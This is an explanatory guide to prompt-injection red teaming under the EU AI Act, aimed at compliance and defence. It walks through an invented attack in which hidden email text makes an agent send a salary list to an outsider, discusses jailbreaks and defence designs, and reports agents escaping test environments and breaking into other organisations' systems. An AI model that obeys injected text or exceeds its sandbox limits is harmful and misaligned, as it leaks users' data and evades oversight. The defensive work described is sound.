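# Setting up a red-team programme for prompt injection under the EU's cybersecurity rules for general-purpose AI models

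## What prompt injection is, and which developers the rules cover

Prompt injection is an attack in which text given to an AI model makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. It works against large language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants. Against a plain chatbot, the attack may produce nothing worse than a silly answer. It is more serious when developers connect a model to mailboxes, files and web browsers, because the attacker can then reach whatever the model can reach. According to David C's 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection as the first attack to consider when building on language models.

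Developers look for these weaknesses by attacking their own products, a practice called red teaming. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the largest developers to test their most capable models against attack and to give those models adequate cybersecurity protection. The EU began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026.

### One stream of text

An email assistant built on a language model works with text from three sources: the developer's standing instructions, usually called the system prompt; the user's request; and outside content that the application fetches, such as the messages in the inbox. The application joins all of this into one sequence and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates a likely next token, adds it to the end, and repeats until the reply is complete.

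A well-written traditional database program sends commands and customer data through separate channels, so if a customer types a command into the "name" field, the program simply stores it as a name. A language model takes in instructions and data through a single channel. As David C puts it, under the hood "there is only ever 'next token'".

Developers put markers around the user's request and around fetched content, and they train models to give the developer's instructions more weight. But the markers are tokens in the same stream as the text they label, and the training makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions without ruling it out. Models are also trained to carry out requests, and a request inside an email looks much like one from the user. The model usually treats the email as something to summarise, but it sometimes carries out the request.

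### The email assistant, step by step

The following case is invented, but it uses only ordinary parts.

1. A developer gives a model three tools: one reads the user's mailbox, one opens files in her document store, and one sends mail in her name. The standing instructions tell the model to help with her correspondence.
2. An outsider who knows her address, and has no access to any of her systems, sends her what looks like a routine query from a supplier. Below the signature, in white letters on a white background, is a paragraph meant for the assistant. It asks for the company's salary list to go to an outside address.
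3. The next morning the user asks the assistant to summarise her new mail.
4. The application fetches the messages and adds their text to the stream. The colour of the letters disappears at this point, so the paragraph that the user could not see reaches the model as plain text like any other.
5. The model's next output is a call to the file tool. The application carries it out, and the salary list enters the stream.
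6. The model then produces a call to the mail tool, with the file attached and the attacker's address filled in. The application carries that out too, since the user has allowed the assistant to send mail.
7. The model writes a summary of the morning's messages. The user reads it and notices nothing.

The attacker here is a stranger with an email account. The entry point is the body of an incoming message, the misused tool is the one that sends mail, and the harm is the disclosure of a private file. The attack involved no stolen password or carelessness by the user.

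Security engineers have long called this pattern the confused deputy, in which a program with privileges uses them on behalf of someone who has none. It also gives a rough way to judge how bad an injection could be. David C suggests assuming the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools, which for this assistant means opening any file in the store and writing to anyone as the user. Without the mail tool, the white paragraph might still spoil the summary, but the attacker would have no obvious way to get the salary list out.

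A model connected to tools in this way is an agent. The European Commission describes an agent as something that receives input from its environment and takes actions that may affect it. It adds that the AI Act has no separate category for agents and that the rules for AI models and AI systems apply to them as they stand.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The attack on the email assistant is an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker placed the instructions in content that the model would later read. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the model's input.

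The direct form was named first. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside published a series of experiments with GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model. He told the model to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained a contrary instruction, which the model followed. It did so again after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term "prompt injection", by analogy with the database attack SQL injection. He worried that companies were already building products the same way, by joining a fixed instruction to whatever the user typed. Within days he had a real example, a recruitment start-up's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Strangers had got it to publish its own instructions.

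*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection to the research literature. Fritz, who co-wrote that paper, recalls in *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) that the group predicted the weakness before companies deployed models in settings exposed to it, and demonstrated nearly the whole range of familiar cybersecurity harms. The attacker needs no access to the AI system. In David C's example, a job candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the recruiter's screening tool treats the line as an instruction.

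A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its own safety rules, such as the one against explaining how to make a weapon. The user usually writes it and wants the result. In the email case, the user is the victim, and no safety rule applies because people forward files to outside addresses every day. Forwarding the files is wrong only because of who asked for it. A filter that looks for dangerous content is therefore unlikely to stop it, and a model that resists jailbreaks well may still forward the salary list.

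The categories overlap. A user can type one message that overrides the developer's instructions and also unlocks forbidden material, which makes it both a direct injection and a jailbreak. People in the field use the terms loosely, so a red team that plans to count its findings has to define its terms before it starts.

### What red teaming adds to other kinds of testing

To test how safe the email assistant is, its developer could run a benchmark that measures how many of a fixed set of, say, 500 emails containing prompt injections succeed. Anyone can repeat the test, and the developer can compare this year's model with last year's. But the emails stay the same whatever defences the assistant has.

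It could order a penetration test, in which testers get an agreed target and a limited time, often a few weeks, to try to break in. They would probe the login page, the mail server and the permissions on the document store, but might never send the model malicious text unless the contract required it. An audit is even less like an attack, because the auditor compares the developer's conduct with written requirements. The auditor checks whether a rule on tool permissions exists, whether staff followed it and whether they kept records, so the assistant could pass the audit and still leak the file.

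A red team starts from what an attacker wants, in this case the salary list, and looks for another route each time one fails. If the white paragraph doesn't work, the team tries a calendar invitation or an attachment. In a text submitted to a workshop of the EU's AI Office, Fritz complains that most current benchmarks and auditing tools are "static", and warns against treating a secret test set as the "root password to AI safety". A developer can tune a model to pass such a set, on purpose or by accident. His model for something better is red teaming in cybersecurity, with a playbook that grows out of earlier attacks.

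Testing once, in the month before launch, covers only one version of the model with one set of tools. If the developer adds a calendar tool in spring, every meeting invitation becomes a new entry point, and a new model in summer may follow malicious instructions in emails that the old one ignored. A red-team programme, as the term is used here, is therefore permanent. It has its own staff and a budget without an end date, gets each new version before customers do, and reruns old findings as regression tests to see whether fixed weaknesses have come back. The EU's guidance also leans towards ongoing testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes lighter evaluations at set trigger points throughout a model's life, as well as monitoring after release.

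### Which models and which companies

The AI Act applies its cybersecurity duty for models to a narrow group of developers, all of whom make general-purpose AI models. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build them into many different products. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

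Extra duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model can enter this class in two ways. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below that level, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, so a smaller model that runs capable agents could be designated.

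A provider can challenge the presumption. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the same notice that the model lacks the capabilities the threshold is meant to indicate. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

The 10^25 threshold has been in doubt for some time. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relies on press accounts of an internal note. By April the Commission had not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model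 providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments in force since 27 July, changes Articles 50 and 56 but not the articles between them, and in early September Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without a new law, so a developer near it should check the current text.

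The same package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a different category that depends on what a system is for, such as credit scoring or hiring. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the duties for general-purpose models continue to apply. Some companies may have mistaken the postponement for a general delay.

Those duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the company is based. Offering a model through a programming interface, as a download or inside an app counts as placing it on the market. Releasing the model as open source does not lift the extra duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the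 original training compute, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Providers whose models reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The company behind the email assistant may not be a provider in this sense. If it rents a model from a large developer and adds a mailbox, the large developer keeps the model duties, and in most cases national authorities supervise the assistant. If the large developer builds the assistant itself, the AI Office supervises both the model and the assistant, with some exceptions, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

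The European Commission's AI Office oversees providers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August and adds that one set of questions concerned the safety and security of models and their monitoring after release.

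Providers can answer such questions by pointing to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document of July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, the one relevant to a red team, covers only models with systemic risk. The Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, and Anthropic has signed it, as Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes. A provider that does not sign must show that it meets the same duties by other means, and the Commission judges whether those means are adequate. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which has a similar name and more than 180 signatories, is not relevant to prompt injection.

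## What the AI Act and the Code of Practice require, and where prompt injection fits

Two of the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act could cover prompt injection. Paragraph 1(a) requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". Paragraph 1(d) requires the provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Neither paragraph mentions prompt injection, so each provider has to decide which duty its injection tests serve. That decision affects which rules apply on evidence, outside testers and exemptions.

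### What the law asks for

Adversarial testing means attacking a model to see how it fails. The Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that come before the articles of an EU law, explain both duties. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret unclear articles.

According to the official text on the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, providers should evaluate a model, especially before it first reaches the market, and may use their own staff or independent outsiders "as appropriate". The duties apply whether the provider offers the model alone or inside a product.

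According to the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, cybersecurity protection against malicious use or attacks "should duly consider" accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised releases, "circumvention of safety measures", cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. Circumvention differs from the others because a user can get round a model's safety measures just by typing, without breaking into anything. The recital's next sentence lists conventional protections, such as access controls for servers, data sets and model weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model).

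Both duties exist to limit systemic risk. Under the Act's definition, such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, from the provider through the companies that build on its model to their customers. One stolen salary list does not meet that test, but a weakness in the model itself could, because a hidden paragraph that works on one email assistant may work on every assistant built on the same model. Hijacked agents could also add to one of the four risks that signatories of the Code of Practice must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

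### How the Code separates safety from security

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns these duties into detailed commitments for the providers that sign. Its Safety and Security chapter does not contain the phrase "prompt injection". It mentions "jailbreaking" twice, in Commitment 5 on safety mitigations and in the appendix on model evaluations, both times as an example of the "adversarial pressure" that safety mitigations must withstand.

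Commitment 6, on security mitigations, is narrower and covers systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft". The Code cites recital 115 as part of the commitment's legal basis, but the commitment's scope omits the recital's "circumvention of safety measures". For Commitment 5, which includes robustness to jailbreaks, the Code cites only recital 114. The drafters seem to have treated a model's resistance to manipulation as part of safety and reserved security for protecting the model from theft.

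Signatories also promise "frequent red-teaming" under Commitment 6, to check network and physical access management and identify security gaps. A team could arguably meet this requirement by trying to reach the model's weights through the company network, without ever testing the model for prompt injection.

The chapter applies to models and not to AI systems, so the finished email assistant is outside it. But in recital (b) of the Code, signatories accept that their risk assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the system architecture and other software into which the model may be integrated. Integration with a mailbox is easily foreseeable. The evaluation rules also require testers to at least match how people will use the model, including equivalent tools and "scaffolding", the software that feeds text to the model and carries out its tool calls. Testing the model only in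 a chat window without tools, and leaving email to the customers, would therefore not be enough. The provider does not have to test each customer's product, though, and may never see that customer's permission settings.

Commitment 6 exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, probably because a thief would gain very little by stealing the weaker model. That reasoning does not apply to prompt injection, because a weak model with access to a mailbox can still leak the emails in it. The exemption does not cover Commitment 5, and Article 55 contains no similar exemption.

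Following the voluntary Code is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider complies with the Act. A harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request, would give more certainty because a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Under Article 55, providers may rely on the Code until such a standard appears. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

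### Injection testing as model evaluation

Injection tests are most naturally read as adversarial tests under Article 55(1)(a), and defences against injection as safety mitigations under Commitment 5. This fits the wording of the Code, in which Samwald and colleagues list red-teaming as a method of model evaluation and filtering of a model's inputs as a safety mitigation. A filter that looks for instructions hidden in incoming mail would be one such mitigation. They name jailbreaking and fine-tuning (further training, here used to strip out a model's restraints) only as examples of "adversarial pressure", so the absence of prompt injection does not exclude it.

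A successful prompt injection is arguably a failure of the provider's safety mitigations, even if it only makes the model forward the salary list. Developers train models to rank the developer's instructions above the text of an email, and signatories have to tell the AI Office how they intend the model to prioritise different kinds of instructions. A successful injection shows that this ranking failed. A provider could object that safety mitigations are there to stop dangerous behaviour, and that forwarding a file is not dangerous. But it is hard to see why the provider should count that training as a safety mitigation only when it works.

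The provider's tests must be rigorous enough that the results are accurate in the test setting, carry over to real use, and can be reproduced by others. The provider must also match the skill of the attackers it is worried about and use open-ended testing as well as standard tests. Its methods must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice, so a test suite that was good enough last year may fall short this year.

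Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that qualifies as a safe reference under the Code, or the provider searched early but could not appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Injection testing as cybersecurity

A security engineer would probably classify prompt injection as a security problem, because an outsider sends crafted input, takes over a program's privileges and extracts data. If either "circumvention of safety measures" or "cyberattacks" in recital 115 covers prompt injection, then testing for it is part of the cybersecurity duty in Article 55(1)(d).

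The legal case for including prompt injection is weaker. A recital can help explain a duty but cannot extend it, and the article requires protection of the model and its physical infrastructure. The attack on the email assistant harms the user but leaves the weights untouched. The Code also draws on the same recital but leaves circumvention out of Commitment 6.

That last point gives a provider only limited reassurance, because a voluntary code cannot narrow the Act. A provider with no defence against injection could carry out every item under Commitment 6 and still have to explain to the AI Office why its cybersecurity is adequate. The argument for including jailbreaks in the Act's cybersecurity requirement is the strongest, since a jailbreak circumvents safety measures by definition. The argument is weaker for an injection that breaks no safety rule, unless the provider's own documents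 describe the ranking of instructions as a safety measure.

Under this reading, the provider has no checklist to follow. Article 55 does not define "adequate", and the protection should last, "if appropriate", for the whole life of the model. The provider would have to make its own case, backed by test results, that the remaining risk from injection is tolerable. The provider would also be unwise to rely on the Code's exemption for weaker models, because Article 55 contains no such exemption.

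### A hijacked agent as an insider threat

Providers also use agents internally. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent looks the bug up and reads a public web page where an attacker has planted instructions. The agent has the engineer's access to the company's code and can use a stored credential for the server that holds the model weights. If it follows the instructions, the attacker has bypassed the company's outer defences.

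Commitment 6 fits much better here. It requires signatories to protect against insider threats. The Code's glossary defines these as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to the organisation's sensitive resources, and also includes accidental leakage of the model. Its examples include disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have infiltrated the company, and models that copy themselves to outside systems.

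A hijacked agent is not among the examples, and it is arguably no more hostile than an employee who falls for a phishing email. But in that case the person who planted the text is an external attacker, and signatories must guard against those too. The attackers envisaged are roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company, who could certainly plant text on a web page. Commitment 6 therefore covers the attack whether or not the agent itself counts as hostile, provided that the attack leads to unauthorised access to the model or to its theft.

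That condition keeps the interpretation narrow. A leaked credential or piece of source code probably counts when it provides a way to access the model, but a customer's salary list does not. The email assistant falls outside this interpretation unless its user works for the provider and keeps passwords in her mailbox.

The exemption for weaker models depends on the model that needs protection, not on the model that runs the agent. If a small, exempt model runs a coding agent that can reach the weights of the company's best model, the provider still has to protect the best model from that agent.

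A provider that accepts this reading counts hijacked agents among the attackers in its Security Goal, limits what its agents can access, and tests those limits in its security red-teaming.

### One programme for all three readings

These readings are compatible, so a provider does not need to choose between them. Injections against products fit best under model evaluation, and injections against the provider's own agents fit best under the insider-threat rules. The cybersecurity reading of recital 115 is the least certain, but preparing for it takes little extra work, since most of the evidence would exist anyway.

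To satisfy all of these requirements, the red team has to attack the model while it is connected to the tools customers are likely to use, and also attack the agents that the provider's staff use. It needs to test before launch and keep testing afterwards. It should document each test well enough for an outsider to repeat it. For each successful attack, it should also record which safety measure failed and what the attacker could have reached. With those two details, the provider can use the same result as evidence in its model evaluation, its cybersecurity case, or both.

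The bigger danger is that the departments responsible for safety and security will each assume the other is handling prompt injection. Safety and security mitigations often belong to different departments, and the Code makes this mistake easy by dividing them into two commitments. One named person should be responsible for prompt injection, whichever department they work in.

### How Britain and California treat security testing

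The British government addresses prompt injection more directly. The introduction to its voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in January 2025, lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Developers who follow the code must test the security of every model and system before release, and it recommends using independent testers with relevant skills. ETSI, a European standards organisation, has since based a standard, EN 304 223, on the code. Both documents support the view that prompt injection is an ordinary cybersecurity issue. However, the ETSI standard was not written in response to a Commission request under the AI Act, so following it does not create the presumption of compliance described in Article 55.

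California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, is closer to Commitment 6. Large developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The law leaves the choice of security tests to them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

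Enforcement normally starts with a request for information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can use stronger powers, and in serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU. According to Mondaq, a model provider risks the same maximum fine for ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly. A red team's records therefore have to be accurate as well as complete, because the company's lawyers may use them to answer a request. Mondaq also notes that companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office about its provider. A small firm could do this if it found its email assistant following instructions from strangers.

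It is unclear how much of this the AI Office can do at once. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. However, the Commission is building up its technical capacity. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is working on secure environments in which to test the most advanced models itself. It has also put out a tender that includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

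The better-supported date for the first requests is 24 August, which comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed the requests. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) places her post on the last weekend of August, which began on Saturday the 29th.

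More than 30 companies received requests about copyright and summaries of training data, according to Mondaq, but not all of them had to answer questions about security. The requests on safety and security, which also asked about independent external evaluations, went to an undisclosed number of providers. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some.

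The security questions focused on how providers protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks. The mention of AI-related risks is suggestive because the Code includes AI models among insider threats. But the letters are not public, and the published accounts do not mention prompt injection, so they do not show which reading the AI Office prefers.

Virkkunen has been clearer about outside testing. In November she told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they use external experts to test their models, and she called such testing an obligation under the Act, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her statement goes further than recital 114, which calls for external testing "as appropriate", and is closer to the Code, which requires external evaluation by default. A provider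 that relies only on its internal red team should expect to have to justify that choice.

The Commission has since gone further with two companies. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. As far as the published accounts show, these were not prompt injections, because the agents exceeded their limits without instructions from an outsider. But the same weak points, such as an unintended route to the internet, would help an attacker who had hijacked an agent.

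By October the AI Office had asked both companies for details of the incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) called this an investigation, but it was still a request for information. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which draws on Euronews reporting, noted that the Commission had found no infringement. On 6 November the Commission sent more questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were involved. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security practices in response, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She said formal investigations were possible, but neither ECO nor Uuk reports that the Commission has opened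 one.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions, and Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore think it does not apply. But a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. The dispute matters to a red team because it does much of its work before launch, on the most capable unreleased models. Signatories of the Code have less room to dispute this, because they have accepted that they should also assess and mitigate systemic risks during development.

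## Why testing can find prompt injection but cannot rule it out

A tester who gets the email assistant to forward the salary list has proved that the assistant is vulnerable, but a failed attempt proves much less because some message that nobody tried might still work. All security testing has this problem, but it is worse for language models because nobody has found a fix that removes the cause of prompt injection.

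### Why databases have a fix and language models don't

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by sending the command and the customer's data to the database separately. The database parses the command before it processes the data, so the data cannot change what the command does. An engineer can check this by reading the code, without testing large numbers of inputs.

Language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, therefore argues that developers may never be able to fix prompt injection as completely, and he calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Blocking known attack phrases is a weak defence because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

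Fritz made the same point at the AI Office's workshop. He said the core issue was that models don't separate data from instructions, and that it was unclear how anyone could impose that separation on current models.

### Measuring the separation

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi, Fritz and colleagues, 2024) tries to measure the problem with a set of 9,160 test cases called SEP. Each case contains a task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, the text itself, and an unrelated question, such as what a group of crows is called. Each case is run twice, once with the question among the instructions, where the model should answer it, and once with the question inside the text, where it should not. If the reply contains the word "murder", the test counts the question as answered.

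The score counts only questions that the model answered when they were among the instructions:

separation score = questions answered among the instructions but not in the text ÷ all questions answered among the instructions

Scores range from 0, for a model that treats both positions alike, to 100 per cent, for a model that never answers a question in the text. Without special precautions, nine models scored between 13.3 and 73.2 per cent. GPT-4 scored 20.8 per cent, so it still answered about four in five of the questions when they were placed in the text.

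A carefully worded prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3 per cent, though GPT-4 had helped to generate the test cases, which may have given it an advantage. Further training raised the average for the seven other models from 37.5 to 95.5 per cent, but their average on questions they were supposed to answer fell from 67.8 to 50 per cent.

These models are old, and the stray questions are harmless, so the scores don't show how often an attacker would succeed against a current product. Still, 95 per cent would be a poor result for a security barrier. If it held for real attacks, an attacker who could send twenty different emails would have a good chance of getting one through. Zverev and colleagues suspected that the solution would need a new architecture, and pointed out that experiments can never prove separation impossible. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes such an architecture and uses the same test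 cases.

Two preprints claim to provide that proof. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that perfect prevention is impossible in any model that represents instructions and data the same way internally, with no enforced barrier between them. Such a model cannot reliably tell where a piece of text came from, and untrusted text enters the calculations that determine what the model does next. The paper also argues that training cannot fix this, because training covers only a finite number of the infinitely many possible phrasings.

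*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) deals with wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. According to its proof, no wrapper can simultaneously leave every safe prompt unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and make every output safe. If a safe prompt is gradually changed into a dangerous one, the wrapper must leave every version unchanged up to the border between safe and unsafe. Because it must treat similar prompts similarly, it has to leave the prompt at the border unchanged too. That prompt is certain to get through, but it lies exactly at the limit of what counts as unsafe, so it may do little harm. The theorem also does not cover systems that simply reject suspicious messages.

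### What a failed attack proves

Suppose three testers spend two weeks sending 400 messages to the email assistant. If one message works and the team can reproduce it, the assistant has a weakness, and the developer can work out how serious it is and how to fix it. If none works, the developer has learned that those three people did not get the file out in 400 attempts. A fourth tester might know a trick they didn't, or the same three might succeed in a third week.

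If 400 attacks all fail, the team can estimate an upper limit on the success rate of similar attacks. That limit may not hold for a real attacker, who does not pick messages at random from the testers' list. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, notes that benchmarks cannot show that no attack succeeds, and cites twelve recent defences that adaptive attacks bypassed.

### The case for limiting the damage instead

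If the attacks are endless, paying people to find them one at a time looks like a poor use of money. The developer could instead assume that some attacks will succeed, and build the product so that they do little harm. David C leans this way, and recommends focusing on safeguards in ordinary code outside the model. Fritz says that testing should not undermine work on guarantees that "cannot be broken in the future".

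*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees against prompt injection. It proposes six designs for agents that do less, each of which must prevent any untrusted text the agent has read from triggering a harmful action.

One of the six is the basis of CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. One model, the planner, receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the emails but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. The software checks those labels against the developer's rules before every tool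 call.

In the salary attack, the user asked only for a summary, so the planner would write a program that fetches the new mail, passes it to the second model and displays the result. The program has no step that opens the document store or sends mail. The white paragraph cannot add one, although it can still spoil the summary.

The labels matter when the task involves sending something. If the user asks the assistant to send a file to the address in a supplier's email, an attacker could try to change the address. The software can block any address that came from an untrusted message, but then it will also block the supplier's real address.

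Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) takes a simpler approach. Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, it recommends that an agent should have no more than two of these in one session: untrustworthy input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The email assistant has all three. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, block its access to private data, or have a person check its outgoing messages. An agent that needs all three should be supervised.

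Dongol has a computer-checked formal proof for a similar idea. As soon as the agent reads untrusted text, a monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could misuse. An injection that triggers single tool calls can then reveal only secrets that the agent's normal task could also have revealed. The timing matters because if the agent reads an email first and locks its mail tool afterwards, an injected instruction can make it send something in between.

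### What the limits cost

An agent that loses its mail tool after reading a message cannot reply to that message. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) cite drops in task completion of up to 30 per cent for CaMeL and for FIDES, a similar design by some of the same researchers. The figure comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks.

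They also argue that the comparison is unfair, because the unprotected agent gets credit for tasks it could finish only after a person had approved several steps. When they counted only tasks that needed no approval, the protected agents did better. Using OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3 per cent of tasks on its own. FIDES completed 50.1 per cent, and Prudentia, their own design, completed 59.1 per cent. This is a good argument for protecting an agent that would otherwise keep asking for permission, but it is less persuasive if the developer was going to let the agent act without asking.

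The loss of performance is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The planner has no access to the screen, so it must write instructions in advance for every situation it predicts. On OSWorld, a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, the design kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models.

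*Twin Agent* (2026) reports that an agent keeps much of its usefulness when the part that explores untrusted text can pass short hints to the part that acts. But this design has no formal guarantee, so a stronger attack might defeat it. Meta gives no figure for how much usefulness an agent loses under its rule.

### Why these designs need testing too

The guarantees hold only if the developer builds the product as the design assumes. Dongol lists seven assumptions behind the proofs, and the email assistant could break any of them.

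| Assumption | How the email assistant might break it |
|---|---|
| A trusted program runs the plan, and the model cannot change it | The developer lets the model rewrite the plan when a step fails |
| Every tool call and every read of outside content goes through the monitor | The assistant opens links in a browser that the monitor does not control |
| Outside content reaches the model only after the monitor allows it | The application loads subject lines before it asks the monitor |
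| A refused call has no effect that the attacker can see | The sender of the email receives an error message |
| The attacker cannot observe the agent's internal steps | The summary displays an image, which loads from the attacker's server |
| A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content | A memory feature carries over a note from yesterday's email |
| The attacker cannot write to trusted sources | The calendar accepts invitations from strangers |

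A red team can test every row. Some of these faults could easily appear when another department adds a feature, without anyone deciding to weaken the design. Permissions need testing too. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there.

Human approval can fail as well. No attacks succeeded in the AgentDojo experiments by Kolluri and colleagues, but the researchers assumed that a person would review and stop any malicious action that needed approval. They warn that people who see too many requests start approving them without much thought, and that an attacker may be able to manipulate what the reviewer sees.

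A correctly built system can still be attacked. Foerster and colleagues hid a fake cookie notice inside an advert. The agent's plan already included a step for dealing with cookie notices, so the attacker could send the agent to a malicious website without adding instructions to the plan.

Some products cannot work within these limits. An assistant meant to do whatever a colleague's email asks cannot settle on a plan before reading the email. Dongol's proofs exclude agents whose model chooses every call as it goes. Meta admits that some popular uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as background tasks where stopping for human approval would be disruptive.

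Another difficulty for a model provider is that its customers decide which tools to connect to the model. The provider can recommend that they follow the Rule of Two but may be unable to enforce it, and Article 55 still requires the provider to test the model.

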